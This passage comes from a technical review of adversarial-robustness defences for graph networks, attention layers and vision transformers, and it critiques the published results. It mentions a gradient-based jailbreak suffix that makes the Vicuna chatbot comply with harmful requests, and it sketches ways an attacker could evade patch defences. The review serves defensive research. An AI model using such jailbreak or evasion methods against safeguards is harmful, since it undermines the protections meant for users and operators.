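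The first remedy gives suspicious nodes special prompts. One is for nodes with few neighbours, another is for nodes that differ from their neighbours on average, and a third is for nodes at the ends of edges flagged by detectors like those of GOOD-AT. A node that meets several conditions gets a combination of these prompts. During tuning, the method also prunes edges between dissimilar nodes. The second remedy is simpler and similar in spirit to β-GNN. It trains an MLP on the features to predict labels for other nodes, then trains the prompt on the most confident predictions.

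In the Cora test just described, the separate prompts gave 62.5 per cent accuracy with and without the attack, and the MLP's guesses gave 68.9 per cent without it and 68.3 with it. On Citeseer, however, the best ordinary prompt reached 75.2 per cent on clean data and 51.9 under the same attack, while the second remedy reached 59.7 and 60.6. The remedy therefore lost 15.5 points on clean data and gained 8.7 under attack, so it would raise average accuracy only if attackers had altered more than about 64 per cent of the graphs.

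Song and colleagues also report results under adaptive attacks, but those attacks were designed against four other defences, including GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, so for GPromptShield they are transfer attacks. With ten labelled examples per class on Cora-ML, the second remedy reached 66 to 68 per cent on these graphs. The separate prompts reached only 44 to 48 per cent and did worse than an ordinary prompt on two of the four sets of graphs. Song and colleagues offer a proof that some set of prompts can cancel an attack entirely, but the proof treats the model as a single linear step and inverts a matrix that is square only if there are as many prompts as nodes, whereas the method uses a handful.

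### How the costs grow

ProGNN needs the most computation of these defences because it learns a whole new graph. It starts from the graph it receives and adjusts the strength of every possible edge while training the classifier. The new graph must stay close to the original, contain few edges, have low rank, link nodes with similar features and help the classifier fit the training labels. This combines the ideas behind Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, but keeping the rank low requires a new matrix decomposition in each of many rounds.

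In the table, $N$ is the number of nodes, $M$ the number of edges, $F$ the number of features per node and $K$ the number of detectors.

| Defence | Growth of the extra time | Growth of the extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | $M F$, once | Small |
| β-GNN | $N F$, in each training pass and prediction | $N F$ |
| GNNGuard | $M$ times the width of the layer, in every layer | $M$ |
| Soft Median | About $M$ times the width of the layer, in every layer | About the same |
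| GOOD-AT | $K$ attacks in training, then $K$ checks per edge | $N^2$ in training, with a standard attack |
| SVD-GCN | Up to $N^3$, once | $N^2$ if it stores the full matrix |
| KCES | Up to $M N^3$, once | $N^2$ |
| ProGNN | $N^3$ in every round | $N^2$ |

Doubling the number of nodes and edges doubles the running time of the first four and multiplies an $N^3$ running time by eight. Memory is often the tighter limit. Pubmed has about 44,000 edges, but a full matrix stores an entry for each of its 389 million pairs of nodes. One copy takes 1.6 gigabytes, and training needs several. On a 16-gigabyte graphics card, Aslan and colleagues could run Jaccard-GCN and β-GNN on Pubmed, but not ProGNN or SVD-GCN. Jia and colleagues ran all of their comparison methods on Pubmed using 48-gigabyte cards. But because memory use grows as $N^2$, three times the memory allows only about 1.7 times as many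 nodes.

ProGNN took almost two days to train on Squirrel, a graph of 5,201 Wikipedia pages and nearly 400,000 links. It also gave little protection in Aslan and colleagues' tests. On Cora under Metattack, its accuracy was 57.1 per cent, slightly below the undefended GCN's 58.7 per cent, although its clean accuracy of 84.7 per cent was the highest of all the defences.

Two entries in the table differ from what the literature suggests. Aslan and colleagues list Jaccard-GCN's complexity as quadratic in the number of edges, but the method compares only nodes that are already linked, so one pass over the edges is enough, as Wu and colleagues say. Jia and colleagues stress that KCES is efficient and needs no training, but they give no running times, and a method without training can still need a lot of computation. Their algorithm, as written, rebuilds and inverts an $N \times N$ matrix for every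 edge, which would mean more than 44,000 inversions on Pubmed. A careful implementation could update the matrix instead, since removing one edge changes few of its rows.

### Graphs in which linked nodes differ

In some graphs, called *heterophilic*, links mostly join unlike nodes. For example, a fraudster sends requests to honest customers and seldom to other fraudsters. An account may be suspicious because it is connected to many unrelated customers, and a graph neural network can learn this pattern. A filter that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes removes that evidence.

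Aslan and colleagues tested two of them, Squirrel and a smaller Wikipedia graph called Chameleon, which score 0.22 and 0.23 on a homophily scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for Cora. On the clean Squirrel graph, Jaccard-GCN lowered accuracy from 58.4 to 35.8 per cent. The defence did more harm than Metattack, which lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy only to 42.7 per cent with a budget of 20 per cent of the edges. On Chameleon, the filter lowered clean accuracy from 67.4 to 54.5 per cent. Part of this loss may have arisen because Aslan and colleagues set the similarity to zero wherever the formula would have divided by zero, so the filter deleted those edges as well.

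SVD-GCN did no better, reducing clean accuracy on Squirrel to 32.0 per cent, although it does not use features to clean the graph. It relies on strong group patterns carrying the useful information, which can also fail when links run between groups. β-GNN avoided such losses but brought little gain. With a GCN under Metattack, it raised accuracy on Squirrel only from 42.7 to 43.0 per cent, because the MLP it falls back on reaches only 34 per cent there.

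A defender can instead measure similarity by something other than node features. Zhang and Zitnik built an artificial graph of 1,000 nodes in which a node's label depended on its position in the network, such as the corner of a small house-shaped group. They replaced GNNGuard's feature comparison with one based on 73 numbers that describe the small patterns of links around each node. Nettack reduced one graph network's accuracy from 89.1 to 45.0 per cent, and the modified GNNGuard raised it to 77.5. This shows that the mechanism can work without homophily of features if the defender knows what genuinely linked nodes have in common. Zhang and Zitnik knew this because they had defined the labels themselves. The 73 numbers are also calculated from the edges, which the attacker changes.

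### Why altered features get through

All these defences were built to deal with false edges, and their designers tested them almost entirely on edge changes. They focused on edges because, as Wu and colleagues found, changing features alone generally failed to change a GCN's prediction. One altered word affects one number in a node's feature list, while one new edge affects all of them. But an attacker with a larger budget can change many words, and then most of these defences have nothing to remove, since every edge is genuine.

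Filters that compare features can make an attack more damaging. Suppose an attacker replaces all the words in a paper's word list with words from another field. The paper now shares no words with the papers it cites, so Jaccard-GCN deletes its real edges and leaves the model with only the false words. An undefended GCN would still have averaged in the real neighbours. An attacker who can change both features and edges can evade the filter more easily, because copying a few words makes a false neighbour look similar. GNNGuard's first layer has the same weakness, though its threshold is harder to meet.

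SVD-GCN passes the features on unchanged, so it does not protect against attacks on them. Jia and colleagues state that KCES does not address feature attacks either. Aslan and colleagues tested β-GNN only against edge changes. They expect its weight to shift towards the graph network when features are under attack, but that network averages the same altered features. The Soft Median is the most likely of these defences to help, because it gives less weight to any input far from the median, whether a false edge brought it in or an attacker altered a genuine neighbour. It also gives less weight to the node's own features if they no longer fit those around it.

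## ProAttention: a replacement attention layer for text, images and graphs

The Soft Median gives outlying inputs less weight. Attention computes a weighted average, so the same idea should work there too. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) applies it in a layer called ProAttention, which replaces the attention step of a trained model without adding parameters or requiring further training. A model that contains this layer is called a ProTransformer. The paper tests the layer on text, images and graphs.

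### Attention as a least-squares problem

Attention's output for a token, $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$ with values $v_j$ and attention weights $a_j$, also solves a minimisation problem. It is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the values:

$$\min_z \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - z\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j a_j (z - v_j) = 0$, and since the weights add up to one, $z$ is the weighted average. One bad token does so much harm because the distances are squared. A value ten times as far away adds a hundred times as much to the sum of squares, so minimizing the sum pulls $z$ towards that value.

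Hou and colleagues replace the square with a penalty that grows more slowly. The one that worked best on their smaller models is the *minimax concave penalty*, or MCP. For a value at distance $r$ from the estimate it is

$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} r - \dfrac{r^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } r < \gamma\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } r \ge \gamma\end{cases}$$

The penalty rises almost in proportion to the distance at first, then flattens, and is constant beyond $\gamma$, so a value farther than $\gamma$ from the estimate no longer affects it.

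This problem has no simple formula for its solution, so the layer approaches it by repeated reweighting. It starts from the ordinary attention output and repeats the following update $K$ times:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \max\!\Big(\frac{1}{r_j}-\frac{1}{\gamma},\,0\Big), \qquad r_j = \lVert v_j - z^{(k)}\rVert$$

The weight is the slope of the penalty, $1 - r/\gamma$, divided by the distance. The penalty is a concave function of the squared distance, so its tangent at the current estimate lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing each penalty with its tangent gives a weighted least-squares problem, and the update is its solution. Because the tangents also equal the penalties at the current estimate, a step that lowers the sum of the tangents lowers the true sum too. Hou and colleagues use this to prove that the total penalty never rises from one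 step to the next. They don't prove that it reaches its minimum, and the result is not a certificate, because it doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the output.

### A worked example

Suppose four tokens receive equal attention and have the values 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 5.0, the last of them false. Ordinary attention returns their average, 2.15. With $\gamma = 4$, the first update gives these weights:

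| Value | Distance from 2.15 | Weight $1/r - 1/4$ | Share of the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.620 | 23.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.803 | 30.8% |
| 1.4 | 0.75 | 1.083 | 41.6% |
| 5.0 | 2.85 | 0.101 | 3.9% |

The estimate falls to 1.38, much closer to the genuine tokens' average of 1.2. Two more updates bring it only to 1.37 and 1.35, although the total penalty is lowest at 1.2. Progress is slow because the estimate is now very close to one token's value, 1.4, which makes $1/r$ very large for that token. In the second update, that token has 88 per cent of the weight. Values in a real model have dozens of dimensions, so the estimate rarely comes this close to any one token's value.

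The threshold $\gamma$ has to suit the scale of the values. With $\gamma = 2$, the false value lies beyond the threshold and gets zero weight, and the first update gives 1.25. With $\gamma = 0.5$, all four values lie beyond it, so every weight is zero and the published code would return zero. Developers therefore have to tune $\gamma$ for each model, though they don't have to train anything.

The Huber penalty is milder, with weight $\min(1, \delta/r)$. Values within a distance $\delta$ keep their full weight, so the layer behaves like ordinary attention unless some values are farther away. With $\delta = 1$, the first update in the example gives 1.62. Hou and colleagues tested two language models with 7 billion parameters. MCP lowered clean accuracy too much in one of them, LLaMA, so they needed the Huber penalty or a hybrid of Huber and MCP.

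ProAttention doesn't correct the attention weights $a_j$, which an attacker can also influence. In an earlier example, a token with a score of 5 took 94 per cent of the attention from nine tokens with a score of 0. If that token has the value 5 and the others have the value 1, ordinary attention returns 4.77. The genuine values are the outliers here, so one ProAttention update with $\gamma = 4$ moves the estimate to almost exactly 5. The layer protects against tokens with unusual values as long as they hold a minority of the attention, but it can make the attack worse when they hold most of it.

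### Results on text

The main test on text used AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, and four attacks. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the classifier and swaps them for close synonyms until the answer changes. PWWS also uses synonyms, DeepWordBug introduces misspellings, and TextBugger does both. The table gives the percentage accuracy of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The adversarially trained versions were trained on 1,000 new attacked texts in each round.

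| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| BERT with ProAttention | 93.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 94.1 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT with both | 94.0 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

ProAttention doubled accuracy under the TextFooler attack and lowered clean accuracy by one point. In a separate comparison of settings, five updates gave 39.2 per cent accuracy under attack and 93.6 per cent clean accuracy, while three updates gave 37.8 and 93.2 per cent.

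Adversarial training alone did better than ProAttention alone against three of the four attacks, but it had an advantage because each model was trained on the same attack used to test it. Combining the two methods worked best against all four. Under TextFooler, the combination gained 14.7 points over adversarial training alone, which suggests that the two methods correct partly different errors. A developer who is able to retrain a model would therefore still have a reason to add the layer.

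The gains vary a good deal between models. For ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 20.6 to 48.9 per cent, and clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points. For RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer training, accuracy rose only from 32.5 to 34.3 per cent under TextBugger and from 41.2 to 45.5 per cent under DeepWordBug. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, five updates raised BERT's accuracy from 11.3 to 44.6 per cent under TextBugger and from 11.8 to 22.1 per cent under TextFooler. A single update raised it to only 13.8 per cent under TextBugger.

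One of ProAttention's text results looks better than it is because it combines figures from two settings. Hou and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They report that ProAttention raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 7.9 to 28.2 per cent, and they list beside this a clean accuracy of 63.3 per cent, slightly above the original 62.5. Their detailed results show that with $\gamma = 0.4$, accuracy under attack was 28.2 per cent but clean accuracy was 56.0, not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give on a balanced test. With $\gamma = 0.2$, clean accuracy was 63.3 per cent but accuracy under attack was only 9.4.

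The text attacks queried the defended models directly. TextFooler averaged 377 queries per text against the defended BERT and 335 against the original. But these attacks work by trial and error and don't exploit how ProAttention works. An adaptive attack could favor substitute words that draw a lot of attention, or whose value vectors lie close to those of the other words.

Hou and colleagues also attacked the instructions given to larger models. They had T5, a model with 770 million parameters, judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. When TextFooler changed twelve words of the instructions, T5's accuracy was 61.4 per cent with ProAttention and 29.7 per cent without it. When only three words were changed, accuracy was slightly lower with ProAttention, at 71.3 per cent against 73.3 per cent without it.

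ProAttention protected the chatbot Vicuna much less when the attacker could target the defended model directly. The attack uses gradients to find a meaningless-looking string that is appended to a harmful request to make the chatbot comply. In a transfer attack, strings computed on the undefended Vicuna succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time against that model, and 1.8 per cent of the time against a version with ProAttention and a Huber threshold of 0.1. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on many altered copies of a prompt, can achieve a similarly low rate. When Hou and colleagues aimed the attack at the defended model directly, it succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time with the longest search they report, compared with 87.4 per cent against the original.

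The adaptive test covered thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but not 0.1, which had done best. At 0.3, attacks succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time with transferred strings and 78.6 per cent with strings computed on the defended model. ProAttention lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by an average of 10.4 percentage points across all search lengths, but only with the best of the three thresholds chosen separately for each length.

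### Results on images

The largest gains are on images, but they are also the least certain. Hou and colleagues added ProAttention to ViT, a standard vision transformer with 86 million parameters, and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of projected gradient descent. They report that accuracy at a budget of 8/255 per pixel rose from 0.26 to 33.4 per cent. Beside this they list a clean accuracy of 98.40 per cent, which again comes from a different setting. The four figures in the defended model's results row each come from a different setting, so the table below groups results by setting (accuracy in per cent).

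| ViT on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.74 | 34.61 | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| $\gamma = 2$, 3 updates | 98.40 | 56.41 | 6.19 | 2.95 |
| $\gamma = 4$, 3 updates | 95.79 | 65.15 | 12.65 | 6.47 |
| $\gamma = 4$, 5 updates | 93.43 | 76.75 | 37.56 | 23.34 |
| $\gamma = 4$, 8 updates | 91.36 | 76.16 | 47.22 | 33.40 |

The setting that reaches 33.4 per cent accuracy misclassifies 8.6 per cent of clean images, almost seven times as many as the original model. It also needs eight updates, while the layer's efficiency claims are based on no more than three. With three updates and the same $\gamma$, accuracy at 8/255 is 6.5 per cent.

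The image tests used only FGSM and this short version of PGD, and some of the results look like gradient masking. At 1/255 with $\gamma = 4$, one update gave 26.2 per cent accuracy under PGD and 52.8 per cent under FGSM, and PGD should do more damage. With six updates, accuracy was 77.4 per cent under PGD and 76.0 per cent under FGSM. Athalye and colleagues list a simpler attack beating a stronger one as the first symptom of gradient masking.

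Part of the reason may be a poorly chosen step size. Each PGD step moved a pixel by 2/255, so at a budget of 1/255 the attack could only move pixels from one end of their allowed range to the other. PGD was stronger than FGSM at larger budgets, but the results there are also suspicious. Going from three updates to six raised accuracy at 8/255 from 6.5 to 28.9 per cent under PGD, but only from 47.4 to 48.2 per cent under FGSM. Each update adds computations that PGD has to differentiate through, so some of the gain may come only from a gradient that is harder to follow. AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack would help to settle this, but Hou and colleagues ran neither on their image models.

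On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ProAttention raised ViT's accuracy under PGD from 30.2 to 65.6 per cent at 1/255 and from 0 to 13.0 per cent at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 90.7 to 88.6 per cent. The doubts about the earlier results apply here too, because the attacks were the same.

### Results on graphs

The graph results are the best supported of the three. Hou and colleagues added ProAttention to a graph attention network (GAT) and attacked the graph's edges with PGD, computing the attack on the defended model itself. The attack therefore takes the defence into account, although PGD is general-purpose and has no step designed to exploit the reweighting. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora-ML as the attack budget grows.

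| Model | Clean | 10% of edges | 20% of edges | 40% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 51.0 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 |
| GAT | 83.5 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| GAT with ProAttention | 84.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 66.5 |

The last row also combines several settings, but doing so makes little difference here. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single update, accuracy was 84.1 per cent on clean data and 66.3 per cent with 40 per cent of edges changed. A single update also needs the least computation. On Citeseer, with the same share of edges changed, ProAttention raised GAT's accuracy from 41.2 to 57.7 per cent and left clean accuracy at 73.4 per cent.

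The undefended GAT was already more robust than most of the defended networks in this test, so the choice of base model accounts for much of the lead over GNNGuard. Both graphs are also homophilic, meaning that linked nodes tend to be similar. In a graph where linked nodes differ, genuine neighbours may contribute very different values, and ProAttention might discard useful ones.

### Running time and memory

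For $N$ tokens with values of length $D$, ordinary attention takes about $2N^2D$ basic operations: $N^2D$ for the attention weights and $N^2D$ for the average. Each ProAttention update takes another $N^2D$ for the distances and $N^2D$ for the new average. Hou and colleagues count the updates as replacing the original average, so $K$ updates bring the total to $(1+2K)N^2D$. The attention step therefore takes 3.5 times as many operations with three updates, and 8.5 times as many with the eight used for the best image result.

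The whole model slows down less than this, because attention is only part of the computation. On AG News, BERT took 6.14 milliseconds per prediction without ProAttention, 9.04 with one update, 14.34 with three and 19.89 with five. The 39.2 per cent result under TextFooler used five updates. Attention takes up a larger share of the computation as texts get longer, so the slowdown should be larger for long documents. Adversarial training leaves BERT's prediction speed unchanged.

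Memory may be a harder limit for large language models. ProAttention needs the full table of attention weights, a table of distances and a table of new weights, each with $N^2$ entries. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each table has 16.8 million entries per attention head. Many current implementations of attention save memory by never storing a table of this size.

### Other attempts to make attention robust

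ProAttention had a predecessor that judges tokens by their keys. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, start from the fact that attention resembles a classical way of estimating an unknown function, in which one averages the known values near the point of interest. If all keys have the same length, then $\lVert q - k_j\rVert^2$ differs from $-2\,q\cdot k_j$ only by a constant, and softmax attention gives each value a weight that falls off as a bell curve with the distance between query and key. Implicitly, this relies on an estimate of how densely the keys lie around the query, and outlying keys distort that estimate. The robust version multiplies each token's contribution by a factor $\omega_j$ that is small for outliers:

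$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{joint}}\, v_j\, \kappa(q-k_j)}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{marginal}}\, \kappa(q-k_j)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the bell curve. The factors in the denominator depend on the keys, and those in the numerator depend jointly on the keys and values.

Han and colleagues trained small vision transformers on ImageNet with and without this layer and attacked them with a budget of 1/255. Their best variant raised accuracy from 41.8 to 44.5 per cent under 20-step PGD and from 48.3 to 52.6 per cent under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Clean accuracy also rose, from 72.2 to 73.2 per cent. This variant solves an optimisation problem in every layer and was so slow that they left it out of their speed comparison. A faster variant estimates its factors in a single step and did almost as well.

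They also tried a median-based version, which draws several random subsets of the tokens, estimates the density of keys around the query from each, and computes attention only over the subset with the median estimate. On Wikipedia articles in which an attacker had replaced words with "AAA", this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 74.6 to 52.1. On clean text, perplexity rose slightly, from 34.3 to 34.7, because the model uses only part of its input.

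*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) is a simpler redesign that changes how attention weights are computed, which ProAttention leaves alone. Govindarajan and colleagues point out that a token with a long key vector can attract attention from every query that points in roughly its direction. Their layer scales all keys to length 1, so the score depends only on the key's direction and the query, and each query still controls how sharply its attention is focused. An attacker can no longer gain attention by lengthening a key, but can still do so by changing its direction. The model must be trained with the new layer, which adds almost no computation.

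Govindarajan and colleagues tested a small vision transformer on ImageNet, including a version with *elliptical attention*, a 2024 design that compares queries and keys with a different scale in each dimension. They included AutoAttack, which neither Hou and colleagues nor Han and colleagues used in their image tests. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Attention | Clean | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
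| Standard | 72.50 | 43.65 | 47.17 | 26.57 |
| Elliptical | 71.53 | 46.30 | 57.96 | 27.35 |
| QUEST | 73.33 | 45.26 | 50.70 | 27.29 |
| Elliptical and QUEST | 72.48 | 47.25 | 59.15 | 28.54 |

Elliptical attention gained 10.8 points under SPSA but only 0.8 under AutoAttack, so a test with SPSA alone would have made it look like a strong defence. QUEST's advantage shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7. ProAttention's results on images could also overstate its robustness, and no independent team seems to have published a re-test of it.

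*Robustness Tokens* (2025) gives a vision transformer a few extra learned tokens, which the developer keeps secret, without changing the attention formula. Every other token can attend to them, and they help keep the model's internal values stable under attack. They improved robustness to attacks computed without knowledge of the tokens and hardly affected performance on clean images. But the tokens are quick to train, and according to the paper, an attacker might train similar ones and use them to build a better attack.

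### How changing attention can increase fragility

Differential attention, which Ye and colleagues introduced in the Differential Transformer, was designed to make language models focus on relevant text. It computes two tables of attention weights, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{output} = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$$

Attention that both tables give to irrelevant tokens cancels out. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) found that this cancellation often amplifies an attacker's changes instead of removing them.

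Their explanation concerns how the two tables react to a small change in the input. Let $\rho$ now stand for the size of $A_2$'s gradient relative to $A_1$'s, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two gradients. The gradient of the difference is then as large as that of $A_1$ multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2\rho^2 - 2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the usual starting value, and gradients of equal size, the factor is 0.2 if the two tables' gradients point in the same direction and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. Training encourages opposed gradients because the subtraction sharpens the focus most when $A_1$ rises where $A_2$ falls. Takahashi and colleagues found mostly opposed gradients in single-layer vision transformers.

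In these small models on CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 changed the predictions for 85.0 per cent of images when $\lambda$ started at 0.8. When $\lambda$ started at 0.5, the attack changed 40.7 per cent, and clean accuracy was only one point lower. The attack's success rate also fell when $\lambda$ started above 0.8, to 41.6 per cent at 0.95. Standard attention was more robust than differential attention in all the single-layer tests, including those with adversarial patches.

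Models with differential attention became more robust to attacks at 1/255 as layers were added, and eventually more robust than standard models. At 4/255, attacks on both kinds nearly always succeeded. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise that cancels again in every layer, but their formula can't produce the crossover they derive from it. The formula compares two constants raised to the power of the number of layers, so the smaller constant gives the smaller result at any depth. A crossover requires the average effect per layer to change as layers are added.

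Depth also gave less protection on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. With four layers, attacks at 1/255 succeeded against 28.2 per cent of pictures under differential attention and 23.1 per cent under standard attention. Takahashi and colleagues also found the weakness in large pretrained models when they compared CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, with a version that uses differential attention. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the differential version was easier to attack at every budget. On ImageNet, it was slightly easier to attack with small pixel changes, and the two models were almost equally vulnerable to patches.

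Focusing attention more sharply may itself make a model easier to attack. *PatchGuard* (2025) argues that attention spread over many tokens is harder to attack because an attacker must change more of them to alter the output. Brain scans on which a vision transformer spread its attention more widely were also less vulnerable, both in an ordinary model and in an adversarially trained one. This is a correlation across images, and scans on which the model attends narrowly may be harder to classify for other reasons.

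## Finding and neutralising adversarial patches in vision transformers

A patch attack changes only one small region of a picture, but the attacker can paint anything there. An attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object, so patch attacks are more practical outside the laboratory than attacks that shift every pixel slightly. A standard vision transformer reads a picture of 224 by 224 pixels as 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, plus a *class token* that gathers information from the others and determines the answer. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 3.2 per cent of the picture and touches between 9 and 16 tokens, depending on its position.

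### How a patch captures attention

Nine tokens out of 196 can still receive most of the attention. If each scores 5 points higher than each of the other 187, the softmax gives the nine 88 per cent of the attention, and the class token mostly averages values that the attacker chose. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes two attacks, Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool, that optimise a patch to draw as much attention as possible from the other tokens. ProAttention can't protect the model once such a patch holds most of the attention.

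Some object detectors use *deformable attention*, in which each token attends only to a few positions that the model selects, so a patch can't attract every token at once. But *Corrupting Attention* describes a newer attack in which one patch redirects the selected positions towards a second patch. Robots that act on camera images face the same threat, because attention determines which part of the scene guides their movements. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) retrains the robot's model to correct its attention, and the retrained model runs no slower than the original.

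Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches that resemble something a person might wear. They optimised the patches under random rotation, resizing and lighting, and added simulated cloth creases. They then pasted the patches into photographs and counted how often four vision transformers failed to recognise a person. The failure rate ranged from 40.0 per cent, for a model pretrained on a very large image collection, to 99.97 per cent.

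These rates overstate what a small sticker could do. The patches covered 30 to 60 per cent of the picture, and a blank square of that size would also hide much of the person. The rates also include people the model would have missed anyway. DINOv3, for example, missed 31 per cent of people in a test without patches. Its clean accuracy is 81.0 per cent in one table and 94.2 per cent in another.

### STRAP-ViT: detecting and altering unusual tokens

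In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) propose a training-free layer that finds the tokens covered by an adversarial patch and alters them before the first attention step. They observed that the numbers in these tokens have a different distribution from those in ordinary tokens, and they measure the difference in three steps.

1. A softmax turns the numbers of token $t$ into positive numbers $p_t$ that add up to one.
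2. The layer compares $p_t$ with a reference $q_t$, the average for the same position over a set of clean pictures. The score is the square root of the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:
$$s_t = \sqrt{H\Big(\frac{p_t+q_t}{2}\Big) - \frac{H(p_t)+H(q_t)}{2}}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$
3. The layer selects the $K$ tokens with the highest scores, where $K$ is between two and eight.

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly a distribution is spread. Mixing two identical distributions leaves the entropy unchanged, so the score is 0. Mixing two different ones raises both the entropy and the score. For example, if a token had only four numbers and the reference was (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), a token with (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2) would score 0.05, and one with (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) would score 0.32. The highest possible score is 0.83.

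The layer then changes each selected token with one or more of three operations, in random order. It can shrink the token's numbers to within a fixed limit, apply a linear map that contracts them, or replace them with their softmax. The softmax nearly erases the token, because its 768 numbers then add up to one and so average about 0.001. This is much like masking out a small part of the picture.

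On ImageNet, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters had a clean accuracy of 80.5 per cent without the layer and 80.1 per cent with it. The table gives its percentage accuracy under three patch attacks.

| Attack | 40 × 40, no defence | 40 × 40, STRAP-ViT | 50 × 50, no defence | 50 × 50, STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch | 3.6 | 78.8 | 1.2 | 78.3 |
| LAVAN | 7.4 | 79.2 | 0.3 | 78.5 |
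| GDPA | 31.9 | 77.2 | 12.9 | 76.1 |

If these figures are right, the layer repairs almost all the damage, but the explanation of how it does so seems inconsistent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the altered tokens must cover at least half the patch, and their example uses two. Two tokens contain 512 pixels, at most 32 per cent of a 40 by 40 patch. Either they altered more tokens in these tests or the defence works with less coverage than they believe.

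### Errors in the STRAP-ViT results

The paper's other tables contain mistakes that are harder to explain. For a second model, DinoV2, with a patch of 45 by 45 pixels, the paper lists a top-5 accuracy of 100.3 per cent. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, so it can't exceed 100 per cent. Adding the listed gain of 81.8 points to the undefended accuracy of 18.5 per cent also gives 100.3, so the error is more than a typo in the final number.

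Another table covers RP2, an attack that places several patches in one picture. Its rows for two, three and four patches repeat the GDPA rows for single patches of 40, 45 and 50 pixels. All 24 accuracies match to the last digit, with and without the defence, on both datasets. Two different attacks would not produce this by chance, so at least one set of figures is wrong. In the only new row, for five patches, the defence raised accuracy on ImageNet from 3.1 to 73.4 per cent.

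In the GDPA test with a 45-pixel patch, three of the four listed gains are identical for the two models (65.2, 72.6 and 64.5 points), although their accuracies differ. DinoV2 also became 2.2 points more accurate on clean pictures with the layer, which is odd because the layer destroys information.

Careless copying could explain much of this. The main result of 78.8 per cent is not visibly faulty, but it comes from the same set of experiments, and the paper doesn't show which other figures are affected. The results for two to four patches should not be used as evidence until someone repeats the experiments, and the rest are provisional.

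### The adaptive test and the cost of STRAP-ViT

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also attacked their own defence. They optimised a patch to work despite the random operations while keeping its divergence below the highest value found in any clean token. They report that it lowered accuracy by at most 15 points from the clean baseline, which would leave at least about 65 per cent. This is a much larger loss than the ordinary attacks caused. They don't say how many pictures they used or how long they ran the search.

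A stronger attack may exist. If the layer alters only two tokens and the patch touches at least nine, an attacker could make two of the patch's tokens conspicuous as decoys and put the harmful pattern in the rest. The random operations also protect less than they seem to, because the attacker can average over them, as Athalye and colleagues did with other randomised defences.

The argument that the defence adds little computation is more convincing, although it rests on operation counts rather than measured running times. Scoring 196 tokens of 768 numbers takes a small multiple of 150,000 operations. The model uses most of its 86 million parameters once per token, which comes to about 17 billion multiplications. Even if the linear map in the second operation is a full matrix, which would take more work than the paper's estimate, the total remains far below one per cent of the model's own.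 The actual delay also depends on how well the extra steps run on a graphics card, so a developer would still need to time them.

### PatchCleanser: why agreement between masks proves the answer

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that adaptive attacks had broken several heuristic patch defences, which is why researchers turned to certificates.

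Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, start from the fact that a mask over the patch removes the attack. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can choose masks so that at least one covers it completely, wherever it lies. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2 per cent of the picture, a grid of 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels is enough. The defence then works in up to three steps:

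1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
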